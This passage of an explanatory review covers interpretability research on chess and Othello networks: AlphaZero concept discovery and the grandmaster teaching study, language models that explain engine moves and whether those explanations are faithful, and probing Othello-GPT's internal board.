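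Together, the look-ahead and the late preference for safe moves could explain the retreat better than either "it missed the mate" or "it saw the mate" does, but the explanation would still be incomplete. Sandmann and colleagues did all their steering and patching on one network, and they don't describe how the network implements the override. The last layer's corrections are unusually large, especially in the part that processes each square separately, so that part is the obvious place to look. But in 56% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move had already lost first place by layer 13, so the last layer can't fully account for the override. To explain the retreat to c8 fully, researchers would have to find which components lower the score of the capture on f1 and which features of the position those components respond to. Stockfish's concepts may not describe those features.

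## Can people learn ideas that only the machine has?

Every concept that McGrath and colleagues probed for came from people. Researchers who start from familiar concepts can measure how much a network agrees with human players, but they can't find an idea that no player has had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such ideas in AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They published a revised version in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

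AlphaZero's strength could come from calculation alone, from new ways of using knowledge that people already have, or from knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues were interested in the last two. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks stand close to a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

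"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player or program can pass to another to help with a task. It assumes that AlphaZero stores a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a vector with one weight for each activation. As with a linear probe, the weighted sum of the activations then measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. But fitting a probe requires labelled positions, and people can't label positions for a concept they don't know.

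### Using the search in place of labels

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search instead of labels. They first looked through AlphaZero's games for positions that might involve advanced ideas, picking those where the policy networks of two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61%. Any differences between them must have developed late in training.

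They then ran the search on each position and compared the line it chose with lines it rejected, which had lower values or fewer visits. If a concept lies behind the chosen plan, it should be more strongly present at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of a rejected one. The method looks for the simplest vector with this property:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

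Here z⁺ is the set of activations at step *t* of the chosen line, which is T steps long, and z⁻ is the set at the same step of a rejected line that branches off at step *j*. T̃ is the latest step at which a rejected line may branch off. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's weights, and minimising it sets most of those weights to zero, which helps to leave out irrelevant information. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

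A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as they stand, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some minimum amount. Suppose that amount is 1, the layer has only two activations, and there is one rejected line:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |

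The vector (0, 1), which reads only the second activation, fails at the first step because it gives the chosen line a score of 1 and the rejected line a score of 2. The vector (3, 1) works at every step, with scores of 10 against 8, 15 against 11, and 17 against 11. But (1, 0) also works, with scores of 3 against 2, 4 against 3, and 5 against 3, and its weights add up to 1 instead of 4. The first two steps require the first weight to be at least 1 whatever the second weight is, so the solution is (1, 0), which discards the second activation.

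Layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, and a concept vector for that layer has one adjustable weight for each. Comparing a ten-step line with five rejected lines gives at most fifty conditions for the vector to satisfy. With so many more weights than conditions, some vector will nearly always satisfy them all, whether or not AlphaZero has a concept that explains its choice. Finding such a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept.

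Schut and colleagues concentrated on layer 19 and on layer 23, which belongs to the policy network, because AlphaZero's games produce more varied activations there than human games do. They measured variety by *rank*, the number of independent directions in a set of activations. Using 17,184 positions, they found a rank of 8,269 at layer 19 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The ranks for the raw boards were nearly equal (728 and 730). They take the gap at layer 19 as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. But every independent direction adds one to the rank, even if it only reflects odd positions and has nothing to do with playing well.

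### Keeping what can be taught and looks new

The first of two filters tests whether a concept helps another player, here a weaker network. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes*, positions in which the vector also separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, selecting the latest one whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

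Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes for a surviving concept improved a student's performance on the test positions as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. The students chose their moves without search, so they must have learned something other than how to calculate further ahead.

For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less than the students trained on prototypes. They did worse even when both groups were tested on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be unusually instructive in general, and some of what students learn from them is not specific to one concept.

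The second filter tests whether a concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions in the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games, then measured how well each set could reproduce the concept's vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

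The u's are the directions, k is how many of them the calculation may use, and β and γ are the best-fitting amounts of each. Suppose v is (3, 4) and k is 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0), the closest multiple of it to v is (3, 0), with a squared error of 4² = 16. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the closest multiple is (0, 4), with a squared error of 3² = 9. The novelty is 16 − 9 = 7. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 vectors, 24 pass the first filter and 17 or 18 pass both.

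This filter compares AlphaZero's and humans' games, not their knowledge. Players may understand a plan but avoid it because it's too hard to carry out at the board. The vectors also came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so the directions from those games may have had an advantage. That could be one reason why nearly three quarters of the remaining concepts passed.

### Four grandmasters

The human students were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut and colleagues name in the 2023 version. All four have held world titles of some kind. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player, in three phases at home:

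1. For about two hours, they solved four puzzles per concept. Each puzzle was a prototype, and its solution was AlphaZero's move.
2. For about an hour, they studied the same puzzles together with the lines that AlphaZero's search had found.
3. For about two hours, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. The players wrote down their reasoning, and a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake. The researchers counted 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this includes the first set twice, so each player saw about 24 to 32 different puzzles.

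| Grandmaster | Puzzles per test | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

The 2025 version gives the last score as 7 out of 15, which is 47%, but it also gives the improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16, or 44%.

Altogether, the players went from 13 right answers to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

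### A concept learned and a concept missed

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept in the first test and two of four in the last. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop is on the same square, but Black's king is now weaker. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the black pawn were not on h6, White would be losing.

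In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays its queen to d2. In one continuation, this prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of White's own king on b1. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but said that aiming to advance the pawn was "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans improve the placing of White's pieces and use tactical threats for long-term goals, but they say this description may not capture the whole concept. They also calculated how the concept's vector relates to those of familiar concepts, and found links with space and with recapturing pieces. Those links fit the two puzzles, but they would also fit many other plans in chess, so a player couldn't tell from them when to look for this one.

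In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that the grandmaster did not learn. The key moves in its examples are pawn moves to g4 and a4, on opposite sides of the board, so a player who studied the first would see little obvious connection to the second. This failure doesn't show that people can't learn the concept. Schut and colleagues point out that some puzzles may be harder than others and that a player may overthink. Each test also had only four puzzles, so one mistake changes the score by 25 percentage points.

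### What caused the improvement?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in the average) of 0.12, but that standard error is too small to fit their own counts. Across the 13 concepts, people got eleven more puzzles right, improving on eight concepts and getting worse on two. The gains vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three stayed the same and two lost one. Even then, the standard error is about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven. That is still more than luck would usually produce, but it comes from only four people.

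Luck may have affected the individual scores. The player who got no answers right on the first test improved the most, and the player who got the most right improved the least, as tends to happen when chance affects the first test.

A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The players practised an unfamiliar kind of puzzle for two hours before anyone taught them anything. In the second phase they also learned that AlphaZero's answers were often quiet or strange moves. A player who learned only to distrust natural-looking moves could have done better in the last test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a player who missed all twelve puzzles in the first test evidently had something to learn about what kind of answer to expect.

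Some of the student networks trained on random positions, which gave a control that the grandmasters lacked. A similar control for people would be to teach players with the puzzles for one concept and test them on another. If their scores rose as much as when they were taught and tested on the same concept, they would have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than a particular concept. Other researchers could run this test because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles, but they could not repeat the search for concepts because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero.

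*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a more careful design for a simpler task, teaching people about forks and pins. All the learners practised on the same puzzles in the same order and were shown the best moves. One group received no explanations, one received useful explanations, and one received placebos, which look like explanations but give the learner nothing to act on. If the last two groups scored the same, any benefit could not have come from the content of the explanations.

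The way the grandmaster study scored answers is also debatable. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's, but did not require AlphaZero's move to be better than the alternatives by any particular amount, so some answers marked wrong may have been nearly as good. One grandmaster considered one of AlphaZero's solutions wrong in practice. AlphaZero learned to choose the best move against perfect replies, whereas a professional also has to think about which positions a tired human opponent will find difficult.

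### Does a solved puzzle show understanding?

The players could not have solved the last set of puzzles by remembering the answers, because the positions were new. The rule about wrong reasoning also excluded some lucky guesses. Chess players have long learned from examples. A coach may set a dozen puzzles on one theme, and the student may recognise the theme in a game without being able to define it. If that counts as learning, some of the grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero.

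But a coach knows the theme and can check whether the student has learned it. Here nobody could state the concept, so nobody could check whether a grandmaster's written reasoning matched it, only whether the reasoning supported the move. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a magazine excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, which makes a similar point. The players' comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas behind the moves, but it is hard to tell how completely.

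*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". The evidence for "learnable" is the rise from 13 right answers to 24, which is subject to the doubts described above. The evidence for "alien" is the novelty filter and the grandmasters' surprise. Yet provoking a pawn move, sacrificing a queen and gaining space are all familiar ideas, as Schut and colleagues say. The grandmasters were surprised by how AlphaZero combined these ideas, and in which positions. This looks more like a new way of using existing knowledge than knowledge that people lack.

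It is also unclear whether the vector explains AlphaZero's choice. The vector separates lines the search preferred from lines it rejected, but many vectors would do that, and the preference came from the value estimates and visit counts. A grandmaster could learn the concept and use it to predict AlphaZero's moves without having a faithful explanation of them.

### Sparse autoencoders and plans

Schut and colleagues' method finds one vector at a time. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, can produce thousands of candidate vectors at once. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) combines the two approaches to analyse Leela Chess Zero.

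Poupart gave the autoencoder pairs of inputs. Both contained the activations for the same starting position. One added those for a position later in the best line, and the other those for a position later in a worse line. Poupart then divided the features into two groups, c for what the lines have in common and d for what distinguishes them, and trained the autoencoder with an extra penalty:

$$\|c^{+} - c^{-}\|_1 + \|d^{+} \odot d^{-}\|_1$$

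The plus and minus signs mark the better and the worse line, and ⊙ means multiplying the features one by one. The first term grows when a common feature differs between the lines, and the second grows when a distinguishing feature is active in both. A distinguishing feature with activations of 0.8 and 0 adds nothing to the penalty, while one with activations of 0.8 and 0.5 adds 0.4. Ideally, the d group would contain only the features that matter to the choice of plan.

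The results fall well short of this. Poupart trained a probe to tell from the features whether a position came from the better or the worse line. When the probe picked the better line, it was right 57.5% of the time using the d features and 54.1% using the c features. Guessing would give 50% if both kinds of position were equally common. Poupart writes that the c features did better, but the figures show the opposite. Many c features were almost never active, and some seemed to have memorised particular lines.

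Poupart also picked some features to examine by hand. One seems to respond to the safety of pieces, including the king and a safe square it could reach, and another to threats by rooks. Players have words for both, so these examples don't show that the method can find ideas that only the machine has.

Later autoencoders are larger, but researchers usually check them against known concepts, which makes new ideas difficult to notice. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained them on chess and Othello networks, where linear probes could already read many properties of the board. *Playing Dumb* (2026) follows the same approach with Maia-2, an earlier network in the series that imitates human players. Each of its autoencoders has 16,384 features, which the researchers compared with 93 labelled chess concepts. Replacing the network's activations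 with the autoencoders' versions hardly changed its moves or its estimates of who would win, so the features keep most of the information the network needs.

A score based on 93 labelled concepts rises only when a feature matches one of them, so a feature for an idea that no player has named would not raise it. This is not a problem in a study of Maia-2, which learned from human games and is unlikely to have many ideas that people lack. For a network like AlphaZero's, researchers would need a different test, and the teachability filter is one of the few available.

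### Teaching as a goal for interpretability

Few researchers have followed up the grandmaster study. Lomasov and colleagues noted that it used only standard chess positions, but their work on Chess960 tested familiar concepts and did not look for new ones. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few projects have tried to use superhuman chess programs' knowledge to teach people. It describes a system that learns which puzzles help players improve, but the system does not aim to convey AlphaZero's own ideas.

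Been Kim of Google DeepMind, the senior researcher on the grandmaster study, has since made teaching the centre of her work. She borrows the *zone of proximal development* from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, his term for tasks that learners can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. This is why the study recruited players of world-championship strength. If AlphaZero's ideas are just beyond what anyone knows, only people who already know nearly everything else about chess are likely to be close enough to learn them. Kim told the magazine that the work feels urgent because she wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply. Newsroom America also reported the magazine's caution that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

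Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose replacing the fixed set of puzzles with a conversation. They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, which would infer what a player already understands, for example that the player is comfortable with sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new concept under an invented name, such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles aimed at the player's weak points and answer questions. The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why their moves were worse, and Schut and colleagues had suggested adding something like this.

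Nobody has built this tutor for chess, and it would be harder to evaluate than the puzzles were. Kim and colleagues point out that the learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two players would receive the same one, and researchers would struggle to repeat an experiment or isolate what had helped. Players also couldn't learn what a concept means from an invented name. The user of CIGOL recognised its relation as "adjacent", but a player who meets super_chess_37 would have to work out the idea from examples, and might arrive at a different idea that fits the same examples.

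To detect this, Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the learner can predict if the concept applies in new positions. In the grandmaster study, each player could have sorted unfamiliar positions by whether they call for the concept, and the researchers could have compared the answers with the vector's scores. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do badly, because positions from the other concepts also have surprising solutions.

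## Can a language model put an engine's reasons into words?

Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters puzzles and lines of moves but no explanations, because nobody had any. Language models can write thousands of explanations of chess moves, but it is hard to know whether to believe them.

Early commentary generators imitated human annotators. In 2018 Jhamtani and colleagues trained a network on comments that users of the chess site GameKnot had written about individual moves. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) quotes some of its output, including "I decide to attack the knight". The network had learned this phrasing from people writing about their own games and had not decided anything itself. Researchers often scored such systems by how many short word sequences their comments shared with human ones,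 which rewarded the same imitation.

Later comment generators used chess engines. In *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) trained a comment generator and a neural chess engine together. Lee and colleagues gave their model an engine's assessment of the move played and the engine's best move, and it produced comments such as "Still not the best move here (5.O-O is best), but ok" (O-O is castling). This comment conveys the engine's assessment but gives no reason for it.

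Current language models readily give reasons for an engine's moves, but many of those reasons are false. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar and Oh (2026) split commentary into small claims and checked the factual ones with chess tools. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its claims wrong without tools of its own, and smaller open-weight models got more than 40% wrong. Checking facts doesn't establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the move. Suppose a commentator says that KataGo ignored a ring of stones because the ring was safe. If the ring was in danger, a fact-checker would reject the claim, even though KataGo may well have ignored the ring because its computation treated it as safe.

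Some researchers have tried to improve on this using only an engine's moves and evaluations, while others have let the language model read the engine's activations.

### Contrasts that hold in new positions

Press and Golubev analyse the engine's moves. Each of their motifs, the short true-or-false programs described earlier, should be true of good positions (after the engine's best move) but not of bad ones (after a weaker move) or near misses (after a good start and a later error).

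A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups, each of which has eight unseen positions. For example, a motif that correctly classifies all eight good positions, seven bad positions and three near misses has an overall accuracy of 18/24, or 75%, but a score of 3/8, or 37.5%. Under this rule, a motif that is true of every position scores zero because it is wrong about all the bad ones.

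Press and Golubev showed eight language models four good and four bad positions and asked them directly for motifs. They then repeated the test with their own method, BinProp. The table gives average scores over 100 starting positions.

| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
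| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

Most of the direct answers picked out details that happened to differ between the positions shown. For one starting position, Fable 5 proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, and Opus 5 proposed that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs fitted the examples but also fitted every near miss, so they scored zero. Having to write code probably did not cause the low scores. In a separate test of four models, explanations scored between 4.4% and 9.5% when drafted in prose and between 4.0% and 10.6% when they started as code.

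BinProp (short for "binary properties") first builds a collection of motifs that are useful in chess generally. The language model proposes a motif, and BinProp runs it on 100,000 positions where Stockfish rates the player to move as clearly better and 100,000 where it rates that player as clearly worse. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the first set and 5.5% of the second, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its gap is more than one percentage point and it doesn't largely duplicate a better one. It then returns the result to the model, which proposes another motif, and repeats this for 100 rounds.

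To explain a particular move, BinProp searches its stored motifs for ones that fit the eight positions shown. A motif's fit is the lower of its accuracies on the good and bad positions, and BinProp ranks motifs by gap times fit. A motif with a gap of 12 points and a fit of 100% gets 12, so it ranks above one with a gap of 20 points and a fit of 50%, which gets 10. In a test on four models, choosing at random among motifs with an adequate fit worked about as well as this ranking, but ignoring fit altogether cut Qwen3.5's score from over 17% to under 2%.

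All eight models improved with BinProp, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain is small enough to be due to chance. BinProp had an advantage in this comparison because it could test ideas on 200,000 evaluated positions, while the models that answered directly were given only eight.

The percentages are also more useful for comparing explanations than for measuring how much of a move they explain. A program that returned true or false at random for each position would average about 35%, more than any model in the table, because it would get about half of each group right and the lowest of the three counts would average just under three out of eight. Real motifs can do worse than this because a feature such as an extra pawn tends to last for many moves, so a motif that is true of the good positions is often true of the near misses too. A program that ran Stockfish and returned true whenever the advantage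 was at least three quarters of a pawn would score 100% without explaining anything, though BinProp's instructions forbid the use of engines.

There is some evidence that a higher score reflects better chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from random sets of ten motifs. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets tended to agree with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66).

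They also asked 15 titled players, none of them grandmasters, to compare BinProp's explanations with direct answers from the same models. The players preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the result is consistent with players having no preference. On questions where the players were unanimous, the figure was 74.6%, but with an even wider interval.

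The score measures the program, which may combine many ideas, not the sentences that BinProp produces for readers. One of Fable 5's motifs, for example, can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. To write a sentence, a script finds which condition held and fills in a sentence pattern, then GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the result.

Press and Golubev acknowledge that none of this tests the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp can analyse a move without the engine that played it. They used KataGo to analyse AlphaGo's move 37 and found three motifs that hold after that move but not after KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. Those motifs may be good reasons for the move, but they would be equally good if any other program had played it.

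### Plans that a reader can play from

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) judges an explanation by how well a reader can play with its help. For each puzzle, Stockfish builds a small tree containing its best move at each of the solver's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's. A language model turns the tree into a written plan, and a reader uses the plan to play the puzzle. At each of the opponent's turns, the test tries three replies and continues with the one the reader handles worst. The score is the solver's chance of winning from the final position, estimated from Stockfish's evaluation.

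On 100 puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 averaged 0.622 without help, 0.813 with plans it had written from the trees, and 0.851 with the raw trees. Stockfish's own moves gave 0.877. The plans therefore gave o3 most of the benefit of the raw trees. A list of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork", did not help (0.611).

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 students on puzzles from a chess manual, using the manual's solutions as human-written plans. Stockfish's moves would have scored 0.722.

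| Opponent's replies | No plan | Human-written plan | o3's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Worst of three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of plan helped the students. They did slightly better with o3's plans on the main line and with the human plans when the opponent could deviate, but these differences were small compared with the variation in the scores.

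Cui and colleagues call a plan faithful if a reader can recover the engine's moves from it. This is a weaker requirement than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it concerns which moves Stockfish plays and not how it chooses them. It also differs from Press and Golubev's BinProp test, because a plan for what to play next may be useful to a player without identifying what the good positions have in common. When Press and Golubev adapted Cui and colleagues' method to BinProp, its explanations scored 2.4%, below the 3.1% for direct answers from the same model.

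### Connecting a language model to Leela

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, took a first step towards using an engine's internal state. Their method uses probes to detect familiar concepts in Leela and passes the most relevant ones to a language model. The method can only pass on concepts that researchers have already named.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, went much further with Queen, which joins a Leela network to a small general-purpose language model. Additional attention layers let the language model collect information from Leela's 64 squares while it writes, from early layers of the network as well as late ones. They trained it in three stages:

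1. The language model answered questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check, or what stands on a square after a given series of moves.
2. It learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. In seven further rounds, it analysed the positions after three candidate moves, a second language model combined these analyses into one explanation, and Queen trained on the results that Stockfish did not reject.

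Queen's final rating is 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071. The rating comes from only 32 games, so it is approximate. Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much the system depends on Leela, but only on the version from the end of the second stage:

| Version | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| With Leela and the board questions | 1782 | 73.9% |
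| Without Leela (board supplied as text) | 514 | 9.7% |
| With Leela, without the board questions | 514 | 1.3% |

A rival model that lost all 32 of its games also received a rating of 514, so 514 is best read as the bottom of the scale. The comparison shows that the early version needed Leela's activations to play well, but not that its explanations describe how Leela works. A short program can answer all the board questions from the position, so the first stage teaches the language model to recover the board from Leela's activations without requiring it to report how Leela uses that information.

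GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also written the training examples, graded the explanations from 1 to 5, with Stockfish's three best lines for reference. No chess player judged them. Queen scored 3.51 for the moves and variations it discussed, the same as Sol's own explanations, and 4.45 for fluency. It scored only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for Sol. One sample explanation from Queen recommends moving the white queen to c2 and wrongly describes Black's knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

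Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Queen simply copied Leela's move and then added a justification. They gave it 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and in 53.8% of them Queen chose a different move from Leela. This is evidence against copying, but it also means that Queen's text can't explain Leela's choice where the two differ, because the reasons are for another move.

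The text may not explain Queen's own choice either. In the third stage, the numerical evaluations alone determined which move the second language model had to recommend in the combined explanation, "even if a child's narrative sounds more favorable" (a child is the position after one of the candidate moves). Queen therefore learned from prose written to support a decision already made. That prose summarised lines that an earlier version of Queen had examined, but when Queen plays, it writes the same kind of summary without first analysing the three positions separately.

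Another version of Queen learned from templates based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation instead of from Sol's examples. In the sample position, both versions recommend moving the queen to c2. The original's reasons are that the move supports the centre and prepares to connect the rooks. The other version's reasons are that it supports a pawn advance to e4, keeps a bishop flexible and avoids committing a rook too early. The two sets of reasons are compatible, but both versions used the same Leela network in the same position, so the difference must come from their training.

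*Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Its system, LLAMIA, converts activations from near the end of another Leela network into 32 vectors, which a language model reads alongside ordinary text. A twin system received Leela's moves and evaluations only as text. Twelve players rated at least 1700 preferred LLAMIA's commentary to the twin's in 72.2% of 180 judgments.

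When Harini S I and colleagues retrained LLAMIA with some of the vectors swapped for those from other positions, its scores fell towards the twin's, and swapping more vectors lowered them further. LLAMIA's output therefore depends on what Leela's activations contain. But its training rewarded commentary that GPT-4o rated highly, whether or not it matched Leela's computation. LLAMIA also commented on moves that players had made, so it wasn't explaining Leela's choices.

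### What would show that an explanation is faithful?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that use one language model to describe another's activations. In one set of tests, the describing model answered questions such as which currency a country uses, when only the other model had seen the country's name. With the most successful method, a describer based on Llama 3 got 64% right on average, but the original Llama 3 also got 64% right when it saw only the text. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a description reveals anything beyond the input. When Li and colleagues arranged for the two models to know different facts, the describer often answered from its own knowledge instead of the other model's.

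A chess explanation could go wrong in the same way. The language model could recover the position from Leela's activations, find its own reason for the move and present it as Leela's.

One way to test an explanation would be to see whether it helps readers predict the engine's moves in altered positions. In the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, we might think that Leela's network sacrifices a knight on g6 because a rook can then give checkmate on h4. If that explanation is right, the network should stop favouring the sacrifice when a piece on h6 blocks the checkmate, but not after a small change elsewhere that leaves the checkmate intact. One group of readers could make predictions with the explanation and another group without it. If the first group did no better, they would have learned nothing new about Leela from the explanation. The most useful positions would be those that Leela gets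 wrong, because readers who simply look for the best move would fail to predict Leela's.

Cui and colleagues came closest to running this test, since their readers had to respond to different replies from the opponent. But they scored how well the readers played, not how well they predicted Stockfish's moves, and they didn't alter a position to check a particular reason. Press and Golubev also used unseen positions to test predictions, but these were predictions of Stockfish's evaluations rather than its moves.

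Even perfect predictions couldn't distinguish the three Nim programs, so a stricter test has to change the network's activations. If the checkmate on h4 is the reason for the sacrifice, patching the activations for h4 should make the knight move less likely. Jenner and colleagues found this effect in puzzles of this kind. With a system like Queen, researchers could also check whether the explanation changes. If Leela's network no longer chose the sacrifice but the language model still recommended it because of the checkmate, the explanation would not reflect what drove Leela's choice. Researchers could also use steering to weaken the network's tendency to choose safe moves, then check whether the explanations stop citing safety.

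Bhaskar et al. and Harini S I et al. removed or scrambled what the language model received and measured how well it then performed. Neither group reports a test that compares the model's stated reasons with the parts of Leela that caused a move.

The puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten" would be a hard test for any such system. In one of them, a mate in two, Leela's network moves its queen back to c8, and a fluent commentator might explain that this keeps the queen safe. A faithful explanation would also have to mention that the network strongly favoured the winning capture on f1 until its last layers. Queen can read layers throughout its own Leela network, so this kind of information could reach the language model. But Queen's training examples describe only positions and moves, not what happens between a network's layers, so they don't train it to report this information.

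## Do these methods work outside chess and Go?

Chess gives researchers three advantages. Its rules are exact, so a short program can label any position and check any move. Strong engines can rate the moves, and players share names for many of the things a network might represent. Other tasks, including some board games, lack one or more of these advantages.

### Networks that never see the board

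Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In this row, X marks the discs of the player to move and O marks the opponent's:

```
X O O .
```

The player can move to the empty square, which turns both O's into X's. If the first disc were also an O, this row would not make the move legal.

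Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. The network treats each of the 60 squares where players can move as a separate word. Its training data doesn't include which squares are neighbours or the rule that discs change colour. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to make legal moves rather than good ones. A strong Othello engine therefore can't serve as a reference the way a strong chess engine can.

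In new games, the network's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also removed every game that began with one particular move, out of the four possible opening moves, and trained another version on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

They then probed the activations for the contents of each square. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had error rates of at least 20.4%, compared with 26.7% or more on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed above 25%. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a piece belonging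 to the player to move. This probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for their best linear probe with the old labels.

This is the XOR problem again. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move, and a linear probe can't combine two facts in this way. The network stored the board in a simple form, with each disc as mine or yours, but the first probes looked for black and white, which seem the obvious categories in this game.

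Both teams next changed the network's activations so that one square of its internal board appeared to have different contents, without changing the list of moves. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's eight highest-rated moves. Each wrong move counted as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out.

| Edit to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
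|---|---|---|
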